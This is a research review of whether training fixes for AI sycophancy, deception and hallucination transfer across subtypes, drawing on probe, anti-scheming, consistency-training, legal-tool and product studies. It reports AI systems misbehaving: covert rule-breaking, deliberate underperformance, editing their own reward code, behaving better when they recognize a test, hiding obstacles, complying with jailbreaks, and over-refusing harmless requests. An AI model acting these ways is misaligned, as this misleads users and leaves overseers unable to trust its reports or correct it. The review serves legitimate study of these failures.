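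In three of the four models, the direction based on characters transferred across the benchmark's datasets, which cover several kinds of lie, better than probes trained on a single dataset. In Qwen it did worse. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest replies, no detector caught half of the lies in any model. An earlier probe on Llama's middle layer ranked denials of hazardous knowledge well, with an AUC of 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

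A detector can also appear to miss a lie when the model believes its false statement. Researchers often create test cases by training a model to make false statements, but this training may change what the model believes. *Did you lie?* raises this doubt about several such models. According to Al Zami and colleagues' account of that work, detectors based on activations did much worse on models whose beliefs the researchers had verified, while a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well. The judge's reliability depends on whether that reasoning reveals what the model believes.

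Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on AgentDecept, and report an AUC of 0.943 for a detector that combines probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. But 37 of the 39 deceptive runs used to test it involved falsification, and they note that their strongest results concern this type. Because only two runs did not involve falsification, the AUC is almost no evidence that the detector works on the other kinds of deception its name covers.

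### Instructions and training against deception

A simple instruction can reduce more than one kind of deception, though not equally. Liu and colleagues reminded models to be honest and told them they could refuse unreasonable requests. Across four models, deceptive replies to impossible requests fell from 63.13% to 17.71% (a 72% reduction), while help with misleading other people fell from 78.75% to 39.79% (a 49% reduction). Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 6.25% to 8.50%. It is accurate to say that the reminder reduced both kinds of deception on average, but results differed widely between models, and Kimi K2.6 still helped users mislead others in 83.33% of cases.

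The best-known attempt to train a model out of deception is a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. The study dealt with scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Scheming is hard to observe directly, so the researchers measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such behavior before acting.

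They then tested the models in 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training tasks and covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This is much better evidence of transfer than a test on new examples of the training tasks would have been. However, the effect was weaker in tests based on ordinary use of ChatGPT, where o3's rate of deception fell by only about half, and further attempts to provoke misbehavior still sometimes succeeded.

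The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models behaved better partly because they recognized the tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment evaluation. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model takes covert actions 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 20% of the time when it does not. If it recognizes 40% of tests, its overall rate is:

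0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 20% = 12.4%

If training only teaches it to recognize 95% of tests, the rate falls to:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The measured rate has fallen by 84%, even though the model behaves exactly as before in each situation. In real use, where nothing resembles a test, it would still take covert actions 20% of the time. The actual study doesn't show how much of its improvement arose this way.

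Later work found a related problem in training. If developers give rewards only during monitoring, a model that always follows the rules and one that follows them only when monitored will earn the same rewards. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can strengthen the second pattern even when the rewards contain no mistakes. Because a low rate of misbehavior under monitoring is compatible with either pattern, Shi and colleagues recommend comparing a model's behavior under different incentives and levels of oversight.

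## When one fix works across subtypes

OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models against covert actions, and the models also took fewer of them in evaluations very different from the training tasks, though part of the drop may have come from models recognizing that they were being tested. Results like this are the best argument for broad labels. In a patient with scurvy, seemingly separate problems such as bleeding gums, loose teeth and wounds that won't heal all come from a lack of vitamin C, so one treatment relieves them all. If flattery, withheld criticism and giving in under pressure also share a cause, developers may be right to treat sycophancy as a single problem.

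Broad labels also have a practical advantage. Nobody can list every way a model might mislead its users, and tests exist only for failures someone has thought of. Developers therefore have good reason to look for fixes that also work on failures they didn't target. Such a fix could work because the failures share a cause inside the model or because the same training pressure produced them.

### A shared cause inside the model

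Several behaviors may depend on the same feature of a model's activations. As a simplification, suppose that behavior *j* becomes more likely as the activations move in a direction *w*ⱼ. If researchers steer the model by subtracting *α* times another direction *v*, the push toward that behavior changes by:

−*α* (*v* · *w*ⱼ)

Steering makes the behavior rarer if the dot product *v* · *w*ⱼ is positive, meaning that the two directions point partly the same way. If the dot product is zero, steering has no effect, and if it is negative, the behavior becomes more common. One direction can therefore reduce several behaviors at once, but it can also unintentionally increase another.

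Emergent misalignment suggests that some features affect many kinds of behavior. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, describe it as broad misbehavior that arises from narrow fine-tuning, for example on risky financial advice. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes a folder's files. The model then named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner.

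In a 2025 paper, Runjin Chen and colleagues linked such changes to what they call persona vectors. They computed steering directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by comparing a model's activations under prompts to show each trait with its activations under prompts to suppress it. According to *Where is the Mind?*, the vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would shift a model's personality. Adding a vector induced misalignment and subtracting it suppressed misalignment, so a single direction could track a trait and control it. This is good evidence of a shared internal cause, because the behavior changed when the researchers changed the suspected cause.

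But the names of these vectors are umbrella labels too. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines hallucination as making up facts to seem knowledgeable when uncertain. That definition could cover the invented library date but not the chatbot that misread a staff handbook. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined the replies behind its sycophancy vector and found that few offered emotional validation. A developer who suppressed that vector would still need to test whether the model offered less emotional validation.

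Sycophancy may also have more than one internal cause. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters in small Llama models, with probes transferring very well within each cluster but poorly between them. Deception datasets showed no clear split, which fits the shared signal of deceptive intent that Natarajan and colleagues inferred from their probes.

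Subtypes with separate directions may still share a fix. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, built without examples of sycophancy. The best of these reduced the models' preference for sycophantic answers 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, though their directions were quite different from that vector's. The formula shows how this can happen. If *w* is (1, 1), steering along (1, 0) or (0, 1) reduces the behavior equally, even though those directions are at right angles. The study didn't test whether the role vectors also reduced other kinds of misbehavior.

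Developers also cannot assume that the effects of two working fixes will add up. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined persona vectors in pairs and found that some interfered with each other, but only when steering could readily change both traits.

### A shared pressure in training

The same training can also produce two behaviors that don't share a mechanism inside the finished model. In that case, changing what the training rewards might reduce both.

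Carson Denison and colleagues studied an extreme case in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained models on a series of tasks that could be won dishonestly, starting with a sycophancy task that rewarded agreement with a user's political views. The last task, used only for testing, let the model edit the code that calculated its own reward. Models trained on the earlier tasks occasionally edited this code to increase their reward, which is called reward tampering. When the researchers retrained a model to stop exploiting the early tasks, including the sycophancy task, reward tampering became rarer but did not disappear.

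This is transfer between very different behaviors, since agreeing about politics and rewriting code have little in common except that both earn undeserved reward. It also shows a limit of treating a shared origin, because once a model has learned to seek reward in other ways, removing the first behavior may not remove the later ones. Ye and colleagues also report that standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent the shift from sycophancy to reward-seeking. The experiment used models that are now old, and the researchers arranged the tasks to lead from one kind of exploitation to the next, so the link may be weaker in ordinary training.

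A link between two traits helps only if changing one moves the other in the direction developers want. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer trying to fix a cold, unhelpful tone could therefore make the chatbot more likely to endorse a user's mistakes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues reported that suppressing representations of positive emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it less sycophantic but harsher.

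### One recipe or one trained fix

A method can work on two kinds of failure even if training against one does nothing for the other. Consistency training is one example. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) observe that models often behave well until a prompt includes an irrelevant cue. In sycophancy, the cue might be the user's preference for a wrong answer. In a jailbreak, it is text designed to get the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

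The researchers pair a plain prompt with a version that includes the cue. In the output version, they record the model's reply to the plain prompt and train the model to give the same reply when the cue is present. In the activation version, they train the model to have similar activations on the text that both prompts share. Neither version needs a person to write the correct reply.

The sycophancy training used multiple-choice questions in which the user favored a wrong answer, and the test used new questions of the same kind. The jailbreak training used 830 to 1,330 harmful requests that the model refused when they were plain but answered when they were disguised. The table shows the failure rates on both tests.

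| Model and failure | Before | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing the user's wrong answer | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, choosing the user's wrong answer | 32.2% | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, complying with a jailbreak | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, complying with a jailbreak | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |

The output version reduced both failures in both models, but in Gemini it removed 96% of successful jailbreaks and only 23% of sycophantic answers. It also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests, cutting the share of benign but jailbreak-like prompts it answered from 98.1% to 73.1%.

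These results show that the recipe works on two failures, but not that any one model became better at resisting both, because Irpan and colleagues trained separate models on separate data. Sycophancy here means only choosing a wrong answer that the user suggested, so the results don't cover praise or validation.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to correct one failure at a time, then tested it on others. Output training on jailbreak data alone also reduced sycophancy. This is much better evidence of a shared cause, perhaps a general tendency to be swayed by irrelevant cues.

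The transfer could also do harm. Gemma models produce replies that resemble emotional distress when users repeatedly reject their answers. Training a model against this made it worse at refusing jailbreaks. The researchers' explanation is that staying calm and continuing to engage is the right response to repeated rejection but the wrong response to a dangerous request. They say in a post about the work, *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, that they cherry-picked the strongest fixes for these comparisons. The results therefore show that transfer can help or harm, but not how common it is.

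Africa and Mani found a similar divide when they fine-tuned models to misbehave in four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. On average, the activation version lowered the rate of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 percentage points. It lowered emergent misalignment by 17.2 points but raised sycophancy by 18.8 points.

The two studies started with different models, which could explain why this result seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues. Suppose a model fails on a share *c* of plain prompts and a share *w* of prompts with a cue. Training it to respond to cued prompts as it does to plain ones should move *w* toward *c*. If *w* starts at 40%, it could fall to 5% when *c* is 5%, or rise to 60% when *c* is 60%. Irpan and colleagues used models that usually behaved well on plain prompts. Africa and Mani had already made their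 models systematically sycophantic, so the replies they trained on often contained the failure.

The models' earlier training mattered too. Across the Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in those that had only been pretrained before the experiment, but hardly changed in those already tuned to follow instructions. Compliance with harmful requests, which nobody had targeted, also increased. The average score on that test rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who measured only reward hacking would have missed both problems.

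### Topics, formats and mechanisms

"The fix generalized" can describe three different findings. Suppose a team trains a chatbot to stand by correct answers to arithmetic questions:

- Transfer across topics: the chatbot also stands by correct answers about medicine.
- Transfer across formats: it does so in a long conversation as well as on a multiple-choice test.
- Transfer across mechanisms: it also stops overpraising weak poems, a failure that arises in a different way.

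Only the last finding directly supports a claim about sycophancy as a category. The first two are still valuable, because a fix that works only on arithmetic or multiple-choice questions isn't very useful.

Gautam and colleagues found a fix that transferred across topics. In one kind of attack, a user feeds a model harmless facts about a person's life until the model adopts that person's identity. The researchers trained a model on facts about Hitler alone to resist this attack, then tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures. The attack worked the same way for each figure, with only the person changed. Output training eliminated the behavior for all 44, including the 43 absent from training.

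Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is harder to classify. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified 37,657 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic decided to work on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

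Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, versus an average of 15% in other domains. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18%) as when they did not (9%). Anthropic therefore wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude gave two replies to each scenario, and another instance of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles.

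Anthropic tested its new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and the rate also fell in the other domains. Because the test was deliberately difficult, this result doesn't mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%.

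These domains seem to be mostly different topics rather than different subtypes of sycophancy. A user who wants to hear that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" them and one who wants to hear that quitting a job without a plan is wise are both asking for agreement with a one-sided view. In Ye and colleagues' taxonomy, a chatbot that agreed with either would be deferring openly to an opinion. If the training taught Claude to withstand pushback, the benefit would naturally extend to career advice.

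The domains may contain different mixtures of subtypes, though. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. In one conversation outside the relationship domain, a user asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from their writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it had too little information to judge. That is an improvement on a different kind of sycophancy, but only one example. Separate rates for the four behaviors would show whether the training had reduced flattery as well as agreement.

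Even the transfer across topics is uncertain, because much else changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic says it can't make causal claims about how much the new training data contributed. Another change to the model could have lowered the rate in every domain. Training two copies of the same model, one with the relationship scenarios and one without, would show whether the scenarios lowered the rate in other domains.

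### Automated researchers and ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger test with better controls. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and jailbreaks. The agents worked on one failure at a time, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

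Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root, so a method that has no effect on one benchmark gets a total of zero. The invented recipe that removed 75% of failures under pushback and none of the others would score 0, even though it removed 60% of the pooled failures.

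The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Some examples show what the researchers held out:

| Failure | Tests the agents tried to improve | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games and a test of harmful goal pursuit | Other games from the same collection |
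| Hallucination | Claims that a source document may not support | Summaries from a different dataset |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | Another benchmark with new incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Malicious instructions hidden in text | Malicious instructions met by an agent using tools |

The first three held-out tests changed the scenario or the source of the questions, and the last also changed the format. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the mechanism the same throughout, so that a poor result would mean the fix had failed to generalize within its own kind of failure. They point out that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and that a fix for one need not work on the other. Their success on "deception" is therefore strong evidence that the fix works when models state falsehoods under pressure, but it leaves open whether the fix would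 work on omissions or instructed lies.

The variety of the tests seems to matter. When the agents tried to improve only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it widened one gap by 11.9% and closed only 2.0% of the other. Similarly, three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks they hadn't used.

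The agents' sycophancy tests covered several subtypes. The best method closed 67.7% of the gap on a test of whether feedback changes to please the user, and 33.3% on ELEPHANT's posts by people in the wrong. Its overall score was 26.4%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the remaining test, where users suggest answers to factual questions. This single method improved all three results, which shows that a broad fix is possible. But the agents had optimized for all three, so it doesn't show that a fix aimed at one subtype would transfer to the others. The weak result on factual questions may also be poor evidence about deference. The model was Qwen3.5-2B, and Guo and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers on questions from the same benchmark had nothing to do with the user's suggestion.

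The experiments on single failures didn't test whether a fix for one made another worse. They did measure general abilities, and the ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in every case is unlikely to be due to chance.

To look for trade-offs between failures, the researchers had agents work on ten failures at once in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. This list differed somewhat from the first and included self-harm and emotional reliance. Another model held test conversations with each new version and scored all ten failures. Every failure improved in 116 of 340 versions of the 32-billion-parameter model and in 141 of 227 versions of the 72-billion-parameter model. Some versions made a failure worse, such as the 135 of the 340 that gave more help with harmful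 activities. Large setbacks were rare.

This is encouraging for reducing many failures together, but the more serious trade-off was with helpfulness. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best version that passed this check had an overall score of 21.6. A rejected version scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten failures, but it refused harmless requests much more often. Every version that scored between those two also failed the check. Refusing more often works across many mechanisms, so it would have looked like the best fix without the check.

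## How broad claims reach products, company documents and laws

Chen and colleagues published both the benchmarks their agents worked on and the ones they held out, so readers can judge how broadly each fix works, but customers and legislators often see only the umbrella label for the failure.

### Legal research tools

Courts have reprimanded lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Vendors of legal research software responded with tools that retrieve documents from a legal database and use a language model to answer questions from them. Retrieval can supply facts the model lacks, but it doesn't stop the model from misreading a document.

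The advertising went further. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, offered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a smaller company, wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext, said that retrieval in one Westlaw tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found no published evidence for such claims and ran their own tests on three of the tools.

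The LexisNexis promise covers less than it seems to. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real case whose opinion someone else wrote. The citation is free of hallucination in the sense that it leads to a real document. The researchers point out that a company could keep the same promise with a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

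Even within Thomson Reuters, executives used the word differently. One seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false.

Magesh and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it contained any false information, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. They classified refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Their 202 questions included 80 on general legal research, 70 on particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 on simple facts and 22 with false premises. They registered the questions publicly before testing, ran the tests between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. A second grader agreed with the original label on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

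The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers and recalculates the hallucination rate from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

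All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, so the vendors could have truthfully said that their tools reduced hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by in-house lawyers, matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate largely because it gave many incomplete answers.

The errors also had different causes. Lexis+ AI failed to find the most relevant sources in 47% of its hallucinations, and this contributed to the error. The same was true of 20% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, while faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of them. In one answer, the Westlaw tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. A better search engine would probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. The percentages are inferences, because the researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but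 not which passages reached the model.

### What the vendors replied

In *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*, LexisNexis says it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. Even that may not have been true, since Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025. LexisNexis also calls the citations "100% authority-backed" in its reply. Magesh and colleagues quote an almost identical sentence from the company that uses "hallucination-free" instead. The new phrase avoids the umbrella label, but readers could still take it to mean that the source supports the answer.

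According to the rest of the reply's title, Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. This is correct, since the rates were 65% and 20%. But the original promise was about hallucinations, and the two products hallucinated at about the same rate.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that the Westlaw tool had been about 90% accurate in internal tests on the questions customers actually ask. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a third settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had included types of question that the company rarely or never sees. He also pointed out that the tool's homepage had warned of occasional inaccuracies since its launch.

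A different mix of questions could explain part of the gap between 42% and 90%. But an overall score is a weighted average, so a different mix could raise it to 90% only if the tool was at least that accurate on some type of question. The definition of accuracy may also matter. If Magesh and colleagues had counted incomplete answers as accurate, the Westlaw tool would have scored 67%. Dahn's post doesn't define accuracy, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

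Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose hard questions and that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday work. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, and hard questions can test that because a single confirmed hallucination refutes the claim that a tool never makes up facts. But the 33% figure could greatly overstate the risk of hallucination in a routine search.

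Outsiders also had trouble getting access. According to Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360 Pulse, Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of the Westlaw tool. The researchers answered that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. They added it to the study once the company let them use it. LexisNexis said its own research had found a lower hallucination rate.

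LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a US attorney who quoted LexisNexis's advertised promise in court and said they relied on its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the attorney $3,500. LexisNexis later changed its wording, and when it introduced its Protégé assistant in January 2025, it promised to reduce or minimize hallucinations.

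### Newer tests of legal tools

The 2024 results are for older products. In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 legal research questions to three specialized tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports separate scores for accuracy and authoritativeness, meaning whether an answer cites relevant and valid law. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product wrote them.

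The specialized tools scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialized tools averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT for authoritativeness. Their legal databases seem to have improved the citations without making the answers more accurate. A single hallucination rate that counted both false answers and unsupported citations could have hidden that difference. Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers contained hallucinations.

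These results don't show whether the tools in the Stanford study have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing from the report. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the products in the published results could look better than the market as a whole.

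Errors still reach the courts. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. One case can't show how common such errors are.

### The GPT-4o update and GPT-5

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the model "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Within a week, OpenAI was using "sycophancy" for a much wider set of behaviors.

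OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The model had done well in tests of math, coding, chat performance and personality, and a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the tests that informed the launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its launch process.

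Sycophancy may even have raised the model's ratings in the user trial. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 74.5% of experts agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it had made progress in minimizing sycophancy in GPT-5. Its system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages resembling ChatGPT traffic. The score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. In early trials, sycophancy became 69% rarer for free users and 75% rarer for paying users. These figures pool different kinds of sycophancy, so they don't show which kinds fell.

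ELEPHANT, the social sycophancy benchmark, does separate them. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the table, a score of 0 means that the model's rate matches the human rate, except for the statements with questionable assumptions, where it means a rate of 50%. The last row gives plain percentages.

| Behavior and test items | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
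| Validation, ordinary advice | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Validation, posters in the wrong | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Indirectness, ordinary advice | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Indirectness, posters in the wrong | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Framing, ordinary advice | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Framing, posters in the wrong | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Framing, questionable assumptions | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Clearing both parties to a conflict | 40% | 22% |

GPT-5 did better on validation, indirectness and consistency between the two parties to a conflict, but worse on framing in two of the three comparisons shown. It also accepted the framing of both parties in 81% of cases, up from 74%.

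OpenAI's statement was therefore true of what the company measured, and the improvement seems to have extended to several parts of social sycophancy. But it wasn't true of every behavior that researchers call sycophancy. GPT-5 accepted questionable assumptions in about 95% of its replies, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. This exception is serious because *Lost in Delusion* linked acceptance of users' premises to chatbots' failures to direct delusional users toward help.

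Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 did badly even where it had improved. When asked for ordinary advice, it validated users in about 66% of its replies, down from 78% for GPT-4o but still three times the human rate. Other differences between the two models may explain some of the drop.

### Separate results in later announcements

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but, in two tests, more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results, because a combined score could have hidden the second.

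Suppose a company runs 900 tests for improper actions and 100 for unreported obstacles, and a model fails 10% of each. If the next model fails 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, total failures fall from 100 to 65. The company could announce a 35% reduction in misbehavior even though the new model conceals obstacles twice as often. A user who relies on the model to report obstacles might prefer the old version.

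Separate results are useful only if they distinguish the behaviors that a label groups together. For example, Anthropic's sycophancy rates are broken down by topic of personal guidance, but they don't distinguish flattery from agreement.

### What companies' own rules call sycophancy

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Ye and colleagues traced which behaviors these documents call sycophancy. In May 2024, OpenAI's Model Spec said only that the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". By February 2025, it had a section on sycophancy that told the assistant to help users instead of flattering them and not to change its position just to agree.

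In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage on mental health saying that the assistant should affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress. This refinement is useful because it treats validation and framing differently, as clinical guidance on psychosis does.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution discusses sycophancy as a threat to users' wellbeing, alongside attempts to foster excessive engagement. It calls flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation "corrosive", and covers honesty separately.

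Ye and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's guidance on sycophancy focuses on deference to users' positions, while Anthropic's focuses on how a model treats the user as a person. The difference is one of emphasis, since OpenAI also warns against flattery and indiscriminate praise. Ye and colleagues add that neither company clearly addresses subtler forms of sycophancy, such as hedging or leaving out opposing views. A one-sided answer might still break Anthropic's rule against manipulation, but Anthropic doesn't call that sycophancy in its constitution. If both companies announced that their models had become less sycophantic by their own standards, they could mean different improvements.

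A written rule is also no evidence that a model follows it. OpenAI's section on sycophancy was two months old when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its stated goals "need to be backed by strong evals".

### Bills that define sycophancy by its effects

In spring 2026, legislators in California and New York proposed rules on sycophantic chatbots. California's SB 1119 covers companion chatbots and children's safety, and AB 2392 covers the AI systems that public colleges buy. New York's A10379 would prohibit unsafe chatbot features for minors.

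All three bills define sycophancy by its effect on users. The March 25 version of SB 1119 describes behavior as "excessively sycophantic" if it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Ye and colleagues found similar language in A10379, introduced on March 3, and in the April 23 version of AB 2392.

Lawmakers have good reasons to define a harmful AI behavior broadly. If a law banned only specific behaviors, such as abandoning a correct answer, it would miss any that researchers had not yet described. Developers could also remove the listed behaviors and leave others that do the same harm. US consumer law has long banned deceptive business practices without listing them all, leaving regulators and courts to decide which practices count.

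A developer would have trouble showing that it complies. It can count how often a chatbot praises weak work, but it can't tell from a transcript whether the praise impaired anyone's autonomy. As Ye and colleagues point out, someone first has to establish which behaviors have that effect, which the bills don't do.

Early evidence suggests that validating language and one-sided facts affect people differently. In a 2025 experiment that Ye and colleagues describe, Steve Rathje and colleagues tested the two separately. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more and think better of it, whereas one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. If a court treated more extreme attitudes as a sign of impaired judgment, the law could prohibit a chatbot that gave one-sided facts without flattery and allow one that only flattered. Results from adults may also not apply to the children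 whom two of the bills aim to protect.

Existing benchmarks wouldn't settle such a case. If a regulator questioned GPT-5 under a standard like this, OpenAI could accurately cite ELEPHANT for the drop in validation, and a critic could accurately cite it for the rise in accepted assumptions. Neither result measures effects on users.

Ye and colleagues suggest that research on specific behaviors could guide how officials interpret and enforce these laws. A legislature could keep the broad definition and have a regulator list the behaviors developers must test and report separately, updating the list as evidence of harm accumulates. Developers would know what to measure but would also have a reason to work only on the listed behaviors, so the broad definition would still need to cover the rest.

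## How to test and word a claim so that it fits the evidence

Separate results for each subtype are only as good as the tests behind them. A researcher with a new mitigation can build such tests in four steps:

1. Name the subtypes, with definitions narrow enough that two people would sort the same reply the same way. Chen and colleagues narrowed each of their ten labels to one behavior. "Hallucination" became making claims that a supplied source does not support, which leaves out the invented library date.
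2. State the supposed mechanism, and the subtypes it should therefore reach, before seeing any results. Training that rewards a chatbot for sticking to evidence should reduce caving under pressure, but gives little reason to expect less flattery.
3. Develop the method on some subtypes and hold the others out entirely.
4. Report the result for every subtype, including any that got worse, along with costs such as refusals of harmless requests.

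Chen and colleagues enforced the second step strictly. Before training, their AI agents had to write up each method and why it should work. The system then froze the text so that no agent could change its explanation to fit the outcome.

The third step is easy to get wrong by accident. If a team tries five versions of its method on a held-out subtype and publishes the best one, it has used that subtype for development. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmarks to choose which leading methods to study further, so they treated the benchmarks as part of selecting those methods and relied on a separate audit as the final test.

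A method that refuses too much can look best if the test doesn't measure how it handles harmless requests. When some of the agents worked only on HarmBench, the methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

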